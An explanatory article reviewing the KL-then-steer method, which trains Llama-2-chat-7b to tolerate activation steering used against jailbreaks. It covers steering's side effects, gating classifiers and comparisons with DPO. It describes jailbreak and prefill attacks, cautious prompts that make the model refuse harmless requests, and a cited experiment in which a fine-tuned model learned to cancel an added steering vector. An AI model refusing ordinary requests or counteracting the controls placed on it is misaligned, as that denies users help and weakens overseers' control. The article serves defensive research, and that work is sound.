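# KL-then-steer: training a language model so that activation steering does less harm to ordinary answers

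## Activation steering and what it costs

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal states while it runs. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator can strengthen, weaken or switch off the change from one prompt to the next. But the vector also disturbs answers nobody wanted to change, and strong steering disturbs them badly. KL-then-steer (KTS) is a training method meant to reduce that damage. Stickland, Lyzhov and three colleagues at New York University described it in *Steering Without Side Effects*, which they posted on arXiv in June 2024 and presented later that year at the Safe Generative AI workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

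A company tests its model, trains it against known attacks and releases it, and then somebody finds a new attack. The company could retrain the model, but that would change its behaviour for all users, most of whom never asked for anything harmful, and people who rely on a model don't like it to keep changing. Stickland and colleagues wanted a repair that takes little effort to apply and affects only the bad cases.

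The main concern was jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test attacks that draw a harmful response, so a lower rate is safer.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers than full retraining does. It leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each. A full table of corrections to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would hold about 17 million numbers. LoRA instead learns two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, and at rank 1, the thinnest setting, these hold 8,192 numbers in total. *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters compared with ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-3. Stickland and colleagues estimate that the two LoRA set-ups they tried take roughly 32 and 512 times as much computation to run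 as adding a steering vector. Merging the LoRA into the weights avoids the extra computation, but then every user gets the changed model, as with full retraining.

### Hidden states and the steering vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The NYU group used Llama-2-chat-7b, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists the model as having 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

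Steering replaces a hidden state *h* with

*h′ = h + kv*

where *v* is the steering vector, also 4,096 numbers long, and *k* is the steering multiplier, a single number that sets the strength. Everything downstream of the addition then runs as usual on the altered numbers.

The vector comes from examples. The clearest case in the paper is the one against sycophancy, here meaning a tendency to agree with whatever answer the user has suggested:

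1. Collect pairs of responses, one good and one bad. For sycophancy the authors took 40 multiple-choice questions in which the user proposes an answer. The bad response picks the user's answer and the good response picks the correct one.
2. Run the model over each response and record the hidden state at the final token, by which point the model has processed the whole response.
3. Average the hidden states of the good responses, average those of the bad ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Whatever the two sets have in common (subject, format, grammar) largely cancels, and what remains is roughly the direction in which good differs from bad.
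4. When the model is in use, multiply the vector by *k* and add it at every token position, in layers 2 to 22.

Activation steering requires no training, and a few dozen examples are enough to compute a vector. Switching to another vector is as easy as loading a different file.

The sign of *k* in the paper's tables appears to be the reverse of what its text implies. Since *v* points from bad to good, a positive *k* should make the model safer. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, with good responses averaging (3, 1) and bad ones (1, 2), *v* would be (2, −1). Setting *k* = −0.5 would then move a hidden state of (2, 2) to (1, 2.5), which is closer to the bad average. Yet in the tables, attacks succeed less often as *k* becomes more negative. The most likely explanation is that the code subtracts the averages in the opposite order from the text. Pushing the model towards the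 states it has when handling harmful text might also make it refuse more jailbreaks, but that would not explain why the tables show the same reversal for sycophancy. Because the tables record the model's measured behaviour, a more negative *k* should be read as stronger steering towards the safer behaviour.

Activation steering was about two years old when KTS appeared. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to find vectors that each made GPT-2 produce a particular sentence, then did arithmetic on those vectors to turn negative reviews into positive ones. At high strengths, the output tended to repeat itself. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a vector without gradient descent by subtracting the hidden states of one prompt ("Hate")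 from those of another ("Love"). Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, drew vectors from larger sets of contrasting examples and applied them to honesty and refusal of harmful requests, among other things.

### What happens to ordinary answers

Stickland and colleagues used MT-Bench to measure how steering affects answers to harmless prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set of 80 multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Another model grades the answers, in this case by giving each a mark out of 10.

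These results are for the original Llama-2-chat-7b, without KTS training. In the "prefill" attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

| Steering multiplier *k* | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Prefill ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no steering) | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| −0.25 | 19.5 | 88 | 6.24 |
| −0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |

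Steering at −0.5 lowers the MT-Bench helpfulness score by about half a point and improves protection against jailbreaks by one percentage point, which is too little to justify the loss. At −0.75 the protection starts to look worthwhile, at least against prefill attacks, but the MT-Bench score has lost more than a quarter of its value. The step from −0.5 to −0.75 lowers the score nearly three times as much as the previous two steps combined. It also brings most of the safety gain, so an operator who stops at −0.5 to avoid the larger loss gives up most of the protection.

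Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also warn that marking answers one at a time can miss subtle differences, and that the marks may shift if the judge changes. The fall from 6.53 to 4.67 is large enough to be meaningful, but with 80 questions, the gap between 6.24 and 6.05 may not be.

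The size of the bill depends on the vector. With the anti-sycophancy vector at *k* = −1, the same untrained model went along with the user's suggested answer 41% of the time instead of 71%, and MT-Bench slipped only to 6.45. At −1.5 sycophancy fell further, to 28%, but MT-Bench dropped to 6.13 and the model chose fewer correct answers than it had at −1. (The multipliers of the two vectors are not comparable, because the vectors may differ in length.)

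According to Stickland and colleagues, the damage occurs because hidden states like these never arose during training, so the model's later layers haven't learned to process them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces hidden states that no ordinary prompt could produce. The result covers both random vectors and vectors computed from a difference of averages, as these are. Even if a vector is designed to produce a natural hidden state at one token, the hidden state at the next token is unnatural again.

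That establishes the first half of the NYU explanation, that the states are new to the model, but not how much harm they do. Leaving the natural set cannot explain the harm by itself, since a tiny *k* also leaves it and does little harm. Distance from the set must matter too. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the hidden states from training as a thin, densely populated region and assumes, without deriving it, that the rest of the network decodes a state less reliably the further it lies outside that region. This assumption fits the slow start and sudden drop in the table above. Still, the NYU explanation is best read as plausible, with only its first half established.

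### Why some studies found almost no cost

Other tests found smaller losses. Turner and colleagues steered a model with a vector that makes it talk about weddings, and found a negligible effect on its answers to ConceptNet, a collection of factual sentences with a missing word. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, by a couple of percentage points. That work also found that open-ended text got visibly worse at large strengths.

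Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Filling in a missing word or choosing a multiple-choice letter takes one prediction. An MT-Bench answer takes hundreds of steered predictions, each building on text the steered model has already written. A single-prediction test can therefore show no harm even when steering makes the model's long answers much worse.

Raj made the most careful attempt so far to find out how much steering a model can take. The study covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-2-chat-7b among them, and seven behaviours, each steered up and down, which makes 56 cases. For every case Raj picked the setting with the largest effect on the behaviour, subject to a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three multiple-choice benchmarks, then froze that setting and checked it on fresh questions. With a limit of one percentage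 point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer at all. Of the other 24 settings only nine held up on the fresh questions, and none of those nine was on Llama 2. With a limit of three points, 40 out of 55 held up. (Raj notes that some failures at the strict limit may come from cautious statistics and not from real damage.)

Settings that pass such a check can still do harm elsewhere. Those chosen under the three-point limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about ten points on average. That test used only 64 questions, and most of the individual drops were within the noise, but the average drop is hard to explain as noise.

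Side effects also reach well beyond accuracy. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored three newer models on 67 behaviours while steering one behaviour at a time. Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a significant effect of one behaviour on another, or some 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Most of the variation lay along one axis, from long, elaborate answers to terse ones. The similarity between two vectors did not predict the effects well, and some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite directions. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An operator who installs a vector against jailbreaks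 should therefore expect other behaviours to change too, and should not rely on comparing vectors to predict which ones.

### Steering only the suspicious prompts

Zou and colleagues pointed out that a fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction, whether the input is an attack or a request for a recipe. When they added a "harmfulness" vector to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, its refusal rate for harmful requests under an automated attack rose from 16% to 81%. However, the share of harmless requests that the model followed, with no attack present, fell from 94% to 86%.

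The obvious way to limit the harm from steering is gating, in which a classifier flags suspicious prompts and only those are steered. The unsteered model answers the rest. This suits the NYU group's aim of a targeted repair, and they tested it. If the classifier never made a mistake, steering's harm to ordinary answers would hardly matter, because every harmless question would go to the unsteered model.

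Classifiers do make mistakes, though, and when attacks are rare, most of the prompts they flag can be harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will flag 90 attacks and 999 harmless prompts out of every 100,000 prompts. About eleven in twelve of the steered prompts are then harmless, and their answers suffer the full side effect of steering. At *k* = −0.75, the quality of those answers would be 4.67 instead of 6.53.

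Bad answers to wrongly flagged prompts would barely lower a benchmark average. If those prompts were otherwise typical, the mean over all harmless prompts would fall by only about 0.02. But the bad answers will tend to go repeatedly to people whose legitimate questions resemble attacks, such as a novelist writing about a crime or a security tester working with a client's permission. Making the classifier less sensitive would spare them, but it would also let more attacks reach the model without steering.

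Gating therefore makes steering harm answers less often, but when a harmless prompt is steered by mistake, the answer suffers as much as before. KTS aims to reduce that harm by training the model to give its usual answers to harmless prompts even while the steering vector is being added.

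## Training the model to tolerate steering

If steering does damage because the model's later layers were never trained on steered hidden states, an obvious remedy is to train them on such states. KTS does this with many different steering vectors. The operator computes a vector for a particular job, such as resisting jailbreaks, only after this training, and then uses it to steer the trained model.

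### The loss

At each step a language model outputs a probability distribution, with one number for every token that could come next. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one such distribution lies from another. For two distributions *p* and *q* it is

*KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )*

where the sum runs over every possible next token *y*. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

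Stickland and colleagues minimise the expected KL divergence from the original, unsteered model to the steered model in training:

*L(θ) = E[ KL( p_θ( · | x, kv) ‖ q( · | x) ) ]*

- *θ* stands for the numbers that training adjusts.
- *x* is a benign prompt.
- *v* is a steering vector and *k* its multiplier, as before.
- *p_θ( · | x, kv)* is the next-token distribution of the model in training, with *kv* added to its hidden states.
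- *q( · | x)* is the distribution of the original model on the same prompt with nothing added. It never changes.
- *E* is the average over random choices of prompt, vector and multiplier.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and steering moves these to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. After training, the same steering moves them only to 0.68, 0.2 and 0.12.

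| Token | Original | Steered, before training | Contribution to KL | Steered, after training | Contribution to KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.168 | 0.68 | −0.020 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.12 | 0.022 |
| Total | | | about 0.16 | | about 0.002 |

Most of the loss before training comes from token C, which the steered model picks three times as often as the original does. Swapping the two distributions would change the loss before training to about 0.13 nats. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens instead of three, but the arithmetic is the same.

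The loss compares only the outputs, so the hidden states can remain as unusual as before, as long as the rest of the network turns them into the right probabilities.

### One training step

Each step goes as follows:

1. Choose a concept at random from a list.
2. Sample 5 to 10 pairs of contrasting sentences for that concept and compute a vector from them in the usual way.
3. Multiply the vector by a random number between −*c* and *c*, where *c* is the greatest strength allowed in training.
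4. Take a batch of benign prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations generated with ChatGPT. Run the original model on them without the vector and the model in training with it.
5. Compute the loss and adjust the trainable numbers to reduce it.

In 12.5% of batches, the model in training gets no steering vector either, which keeps its unsteered answers close to the original model's.

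Each vector comes from a new handful of sentences and gets a random strength, so the same addition rarely occurs twice and the model can't do well by memorising one vector. The multipliers can be positive or negative, so the confusion over signs in the paper's tables doesn't affect the training.

The group trained the model for one pass over 200,000 UltraChat examples in batches of 16, or about 13,000 steps. It trained only LoRA additions of rank 128, which for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contain about a million numbers, a sixteenth as many as the full matrix. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.00001, a tenth of the rate the group used for a LoRA of the same rank trained directly on harmlessness data.

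KTS training took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU, an A100 or V100. That is little compute, but the harmlessness LoRA took only 50 minutes. The extra training time is worthwhile only if the operator expects to need several vectors, or to change them often, since one round of KTS training is meant to serve for all of them.

### How well the evidence supports these choices

The authors compared a narrow list of concepts, which included only those that had led the model to behave harmfully in early tests, with a broad list of many different concepts. They tried each list with and without the unsteered batches and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, where the original model scores 6.53.

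| Concepts used for vectors | Batches without a vector | MT-Bench, unsteered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow list | 12.5% | 6.63 |
| Narrow list | none | 6.44 |
| Broad list | 12.5% | 6.49 |
| Broad list | none | 6.44 |

They chose the narrow list with 12.5% unsteered batches. They argue that without the unsteered batches the model becomes too specialised to steering, which is plausible. The scores themselves are weak evidence. The largest gap in the table is 0.19, and *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% intervals of ±0.15 to ±0.27, depending on the judge model, for the MT-Bench scores of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of about the same size. All four models answered the same 80 questions, so part of the noise cancels when comparing them, but a single score for each setting can't establish a difference this small. Nor can it establish the apparent improvement over the original,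 from 6.53 to 6.63.

A bigger problem with using these scores to choose settings is that the models were tested without steering. The table is therefore evidence about whether the training harms the unsteered model, but not about which setting makes steering least harmful. The broad list might reduce the harm from steering more than the narrow list does, especially with vectors for concepts that the narrow list leaves out.

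The authors report only impressions from early experiments about which loss works best. They found KL divergence more effective than supervised fine-tuning, in which the steered model learns to reproduce answers written by the original model. One likely reason is that a written answer shows only the token chosen at each step, while the KL loss uses the probabilities of all the tokens the original model might have chosen. They also briefly tried a variant of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, which gave similar results but was about ten times slower.

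KL divergence also has a drawback, because it counts every change as damage. If a steering vector made the model's answer to a harmless question more accurate, training would remove that improvement too. The authors therefore suggest returning to reinforcement learning, since a reward for helpful answers needn't penalise a helpful change.

### Why the model still responds to steering

The loss doesn't require steering to keep working. A model that cancelled every added vector on every prompt would have zero loss, but steering it would no longer help against jailbreaks. It isn't obvious why the training doesn't produce such a model.

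Stickland and colleagues argue that KTS preserves steering's protection against jailbreaks because the training prompts are all benign. Jailbreaks lie outside that distribution, so the model is never trained to ignore a vector when the prompt is an attack. They support this with results such as those at *k* = −0.75, where attacks succeed exactly as often against the steered KTS model as against the steered original, while the KTS model gives better answers on MT-Bench. If the training had simply weakened every vector on every prompt, the protection should have shrunk along with the damage. But they didn't study the mechanism, so it is unknown how the model comes to treat benign prompts and attacks differently.

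The results are decent evidence that steering still works after the training. The explanation is less certain, because what a model learns on one kind of prompt often carries over to others. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a report from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a similar experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on harmless medical answers while a fixed vector for a bad trait was added. In one version, the model had generated the answers itself. On separate questions, the model's scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual level to about zero. The model had apparently learned to counteract the vector, and it kept doing so outside the medical data.

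The simplest way for a model to counteract a fixed steering vector is to learn a constant shift in the opposite direction. This doesn't work in KTS, which uses both positive and negative multipliers, so a shift that helps on one batch hurts on another. It also hurts on every unsteered batch. To cancel the vectors, the model would have to infer from its hidden states which vector is present and how strong it is, then subtract it. That is harder to learn, and 13,000 steps at a low learning rate may not be enough, but this is a guess.

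The sycophancy results also don't fit the paper's explanation well. Multiple-choice questions are harmless even when the user suggests an answer, yet steering roughly halves how often the KTS model goes along with the suggestion. So whether steering still works can't depend on whether the prompt is harmful. The published results fit two other explanations. The effect may depend on how closely a prompt resembles UltraChat, or the training may mainly help the later layers produce sensible text from unfamiliar hidden states while leaving the vector's intended effect mostly intact.

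Which explanation is right matters when a classifier decides which prompts to steer. If steering still works on jailbreaks because they lie far from the training prompts, it probably also still works, side effects included, on harmless prompts that resemble attacks and are flagged by mistake. KTS would then give the least help to the users whose harmless prompts are flagged, who need it most. MT-Bench can't settle this because its questions are ordinary. Anyone planning to combine KTS with a classifier should collect harmless prompts that the classifier flags and compare how steered models answer them. Adding some of these prompts to the training data might help, but it could weaken steering on real attacks.

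### Models trained to detect a vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models under steering for a different purpose: to test whether a model could learn to report an added vector and name its concept. They fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA on vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths, adding each vector at a single layer. Some examples contained random noise or no vector, so that a model couldn't succeed by always reporting a vector. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and raised no false alarms.

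Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Five of the models were steered towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions, and all five gave that answer more often after the detection training than before, by between 4 and 25 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the trained models kept writing coherent answers at the highest steering strength, and a disproportionate share of those were the intended wrong ones. At that strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer is rarely the intended one.

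This finding is mildly encouraging for KTS, which needs a model that stays fluent under steering and still responds to it. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to report the vector, and that training did not penalize the vector's effects on other answers. KTS does penalize them, at least on benign prompts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would need its own objective, such as training a model to give correct outputs despite the added vector, and the KTS loss is close to that. Their finding therefore shows that a model can tolerate steering and still respond to it, but not that a KTS model does both.

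In the detection study, Gemma 2 9B detected most vectors whose direction resembled those in its training, even when they were computed by another method, but it missed nearly all those pointing elsewhere. If the tolerance that KTS produces is just as narrow, an operator who computes vectors in a very different way may get the old side effects back.

Larger models may resist some steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer while the vector was still active. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction made it start again more often, but its corrections were no more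 likely to succeed. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such resistance could also interfere with useful steering. The NYU group tested KTS on a single 7-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether KTS would strengthen resistance in a much larger one.

### Checking for lost refusals

The most worrying result in the detection study is that, even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests after detection training, up from 1% before it. This happened even though half of the training examples were ordinary instructions, included to preserve the model's general abilities.

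Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, whether or not the training involves steering vectors. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. In tests reported by *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), however, harmless LoRA training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

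KTS should change the model less than most fine-tuning does, since its targets are the original model's own probabilities. But those targets cover only benign prompts, so they do little to preserve refusals of harmful requests. KTS could also weaken those refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that harmless training examples erode refusals when the model would at first have refused the request and the training answer complies with it. The gap between the two responses has to be large, and the model must have no superficial way to close it. A vector that makes the model refuse a harmless prompt creates this kind of example, because the KTS loss then trains the model to comply.

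This doesn't seem to have happened in the NYU experiments. Without steering, jailbreaks succeeded against the KTS model 20.4% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the original. But this result comes from one model and one set of training choices, and changing the concepts, the strength *c* or the base model could change it.

Before using a KTS model, an operator should switch steering off, give the original and trained models the same harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks, and compare how often each complies. A hundred requests would be enough to expose a jump in compliance from 1% to 23%, but not to rule out a small increase. Even if the trained model refused all hundred, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 3%. This check matters more with gating, because any attack the classifier misses goes to the KTS model with no steering to back up its refusals.

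## What the experiments showed

Stickland and colleagues ran all their tests on Llama-2-chat-7b. Meta had already trained this model heavily to refuse harmful requests, so it had less room to improve than many open models.

The jailbreak test used a new set of prompts covering 14 kinds of unwanted behaviour, from help with crime to false claims about the model's own abilities. Language models wrote 20 to 40 requests for each kind. For three of the 14, the requests were also disguised with ten known jailbreaks. If each of those requests got all ten, the set holds roughly 900 to 1,800 prompts, about a third of them undisguised. GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 1 to 4, and a 3 or a 4 counted as a successful attack. The grading instructions describe a chatbot for a family-friendly company, so an answer can fail for rudeness or for claiming to have feelings. Gibberish counts as harmless under the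 same instructions, so a steering vector strong enough to garble the answers can lower the attack success rate (ASR) without making the model any better at resisting attacks.

The prefill attack is much stronger, but it was tested on only 50 requests. GPT-4 scored each answer between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. GPT-4 also graded the MT-Bench answers.

The published results have no error bars, but rough ones are easy to work out. The usual standard error of a success rate *θ* on *N* items is √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*N*). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals built on this formula are too narrow for small tests, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 37 successes in 50 prefill attacks (74%), the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 84%, and a single request changes the rate by two percentage points.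 On the jailbreak set, a rate of 20% has a margin of about two to two and a half points either way. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of this noise, but repeating the same request under ten disguises adds some back.

The measured ASR also depends on the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders to the same answers from two models, one of them Llama-2-7b-chat. Under one attack, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Moving the cutoff on a single grader's five-point scale changed the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Comparisons within the NYU paper are more reliable than its absolute rates because the grader stays the same, but steering changes the style of answers, which could still skew the comparisons because graders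 can be sensitive to style. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), automated graders often performed little better than chance when the attack or the model changed.

### Steering with and without KTS training

| Model | *k* | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Prefill ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
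| KTS | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |

At −0.75 the two models differ only on MT-Bench, where the KTS model scores half a point higher. At −0.5 the KTS model does better on jailbreaks and on MT-Bench, though one more prefill attack succeeds against it.

The results at a multiplier of −0.5 are the best evidence that KTS training does more than weaken the vector, which an operator could do without training by choosing a smaller multiplier. At −0.5, the KTS model has a jailbreak ASR of 17.7% and an MT-Bench score of 6.43. The original model reaches that ASR only at −0.75, where its MT-Bench score has fallen to 4.67. No multiplier tested on the original model comes close to matching both of the KTS model's scores.

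The results at −0.75 are weaker evidence than they look. Linear interpolation between the original model's results at −0.5 and −0.75 gives a prefill ASR of about 78% and a jailbreak ASR of about 18% at an MT-Bench score of 5.17. The KTS model's rates are 74% and 17.6%, which are lower by two prefill requests and half a percentage point. So KTS probably does more than weaken the vector, but the evidence is mostly the jailbreak results at one multiplier, where the 1.6-point gap between the two models is within the noise.

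The KTS model's lead of 0.10 before any steering may be noise, so it is fairer to measure each model's loss from its own starting point. At −0.5, the original loses 0.48 and the KTS model loses 0.20, so KTS removes more than half of the damage. At −0.75, the losses are 1.86 and 1.46, so it removes about a fifth. KTS therefore removes a smaller share of the damage at the strength where steering starts to help against prefill attacks.

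Steering the KTS model at −0.75 instead of −0.5 lowers its MT-Bench score by 1.26 points. It also lowers the prefill ASR by 14 points, but the jailbreak ASR by only 0.1. An operator worried only about ordinary jailbreaks therefore has little reason to go beyond −0.5.

### Cautious prompts and fine-tuning

The authors compared steering with two better-known fixes. One is a cautious system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation. They wrote two versions, one warning that the request looks suspicious and the other warning that the user looks suspicious.

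The other repair is fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair the loss is

*L = −ln σ( β [ ln( p_θ(y₊ | x) / q(y₊ | x) ) − ln( p_θ(y₋ | x) / q(y₋ | x) ) ] )*

Here *y₊* is the preferred answer, *y₋* the rejected one, *p_θ* the model in training and *q* the original model. The logistic function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability, relative to the original model, rises faster than the rejected answer's.

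The authors trained LoRA additions this way at ranks 128 and 1, on 768 examples, half about harmlessness and half ordinary UltraChat conversations. They also merged the finished additions into the KTS model without further training.

| Method | *k* | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Prefill ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt: suspicious request | 0 | 11.6 | 90 | 3.54 |
| Prompt: suspicious request | −0.25 | 10.2 | 82 | 3.78 |
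| Prompt: suspicious user | 0 | 15.2 | 88 | 4.44 |
| Prompt: suspicious user | −0.25 | 13.7 | 90 | 4.74 |
| Rank-128 DPO | 0 | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| Rank-128 DPO | −0.125 | 13.4 | 80 | 6.17 |
| Rank-1 DPO | 0 | 12.9 | 76 | 6.20 |
| Rank-1 DPO | −0.125 | 7.7 | 72 | 6.01 |
| KTS + rank-128 DPO | 0 | 16.2 | 82 | 6.57 |
| KTS + rank-128 DPO | −0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |
| KTS + rank-1 DPO | 0 | 13.8 | 80 | 6.31 |
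| KTS + rank-1 DPO | −0.125 | 10.6 | 72 | 6.10 |

The cautious prompts substantially reduce jailbreaks but severely lower MT-Bench scores, because the model starts refusing harmless requests. The comparison is unfavorable to prompting, though, because the wording implies that something is suspicious and the authors added it to every MT-Bench question. It would make more sense for an operator to add it only to flagged prompts, but the authors report no such test. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a benchmark on newer models, no activation steering method dominated prompting once the comparison covered a broad range of side effects.

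DPO is the more serious competitor. Rank-128 DPO without a steering vector and the KTS model steered at −0.5 both score 6.43 on MT-Bench. Jailbreaks succeed 14.3% of the time against the DPO model and 17.7% against the KTS model, while prefill attacks succeed 78% and 88% of the time, respectively. Both gaps favor DPO, though neither is far outside the noise. DPO also took far less training time, but it lacks steering's flexibility.

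Combining KTS with DPO helped little. Merging rank-128 DPO into the KTS model weakened its protection, raising the rate from 14.3% to 16.2%, and steering then lowered it to 13.5%. The same DPO model without KTS training reached 13.4% at the same multiplier. KTS left the MT-Bench score 0.13 higher, but not by reducing the harm from steering, which lowered the merged model's score by 0.27 points and the plain DPO model's by 0.26. At rank 1 the drops were 0.21 and 0.19. Either merging undid the tolerance to steering that KTS had trained, or 80 questions are too few to show it at such low strength.

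The lowest jailbreak attack success rate in the paper, 7.7%, comes from steering the rank-1 DPO model without KTS. Adding KTS improved the MT-Bench score by 0.09 points but raised the attack success rate to 10.6%. If the numbers are right, the gain is too small to justify the increase.

Multipliers stronger than −0.125 didn't reduce attacks further on any of the LoRA models. The authors suggest this is because the steering vectors and the DPO training used similar data.

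### The claim of 44% fewer jailbreaks

Stickland and colleagues state in their abstract that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while keeping the model almost as helpful as the original. In their conclusion, they attribute this figure to KTS combined with DPO. The original model's attack success rate (ASR) was 20.3%, so a 44% cut would leave 11.4%, but no row in their tables has that rate.

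| Method | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Cut from 20.3% | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTS, *k* = −0.5 | 17.7 | 13% | 6.43 |
| KTS + rank-128 DPO, *k* = −0.125 | 13.5 | 33% | 6.30 |
| KTS + rank-1 DPO, *k* = −0.125 | 10.6 | 48% | 6.10 |

The prefill results don't match the 44% figure either, since the largest cut there is from 92% to 72%, a relative reduction of 22%. The NeurIPS workshop abstract repeats the 44% figure.

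"Almost as helpful" is a fair description of a score of 6.30 but a generous one for 6.10. The original model scores nearly the same, 6.05, when steered at −0.5, and the authors consider that sort of loss a reason KTS is needed.

In either row, DPO accounts for most of the reduction in jailbreaks. With no vector and no KTS training, the rank-128 version cuts jailbreaks by 30% and the rank-1 version by 36%. This is easy to miss from the abstract alone. In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) credit the 44% reduction to KTS itself, but KTS alone achieves less than a third of that.

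### Steering only flagged prompts

The experiments tested gating with two classifiers. One was a logistic probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's own hidden states at layer 20 as input and adds very little computation. It was trained on 7,500 prompts, half harmless and half potentially harmful. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters, which roughly doubles the memory needed. The probe wrongly flagged 20% of MT-Bench questions, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none. On the jailbreak set, the probe flagged 67% of prompts and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%.

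| Model, steered at −0.5 | Classifier | Jailbreak ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 19.3 | 6.05 |
| Original | Probe | 19.6 | 6.43 |
| Original | Llama Guard 2 | 20.0 | 6.53 |
| KTS | None | 17.7 | 6.43 |
| KTS | Probe | 19.6 | 6.59 |
| KTS | Llama Guard 2 | 19.2 | 6.63 |

With Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, the KTS model keeps its full MT-Bench score of 6.63, but KTS isn't the reason. The classifier flagged no MT-Bench questions, so neither the KTS model nor the gated original received a steering vector on any of them. The KTS model's 0.10 lead is therefore the same as without steering.

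The probe wrongly flagged a fifth of the ordinary questions, so those questions got the steering vector. Averaged over all the questions, the original model lost 0.10 points and the KTS model lost 0.04, each about a fifth of its loss under constant steering. KTS therefore saved about 0.3 points per wrongly flagged question. This is the paper's only evidence on harmless prompts that a classifier flags by mistake, and it involves about 16 questions.

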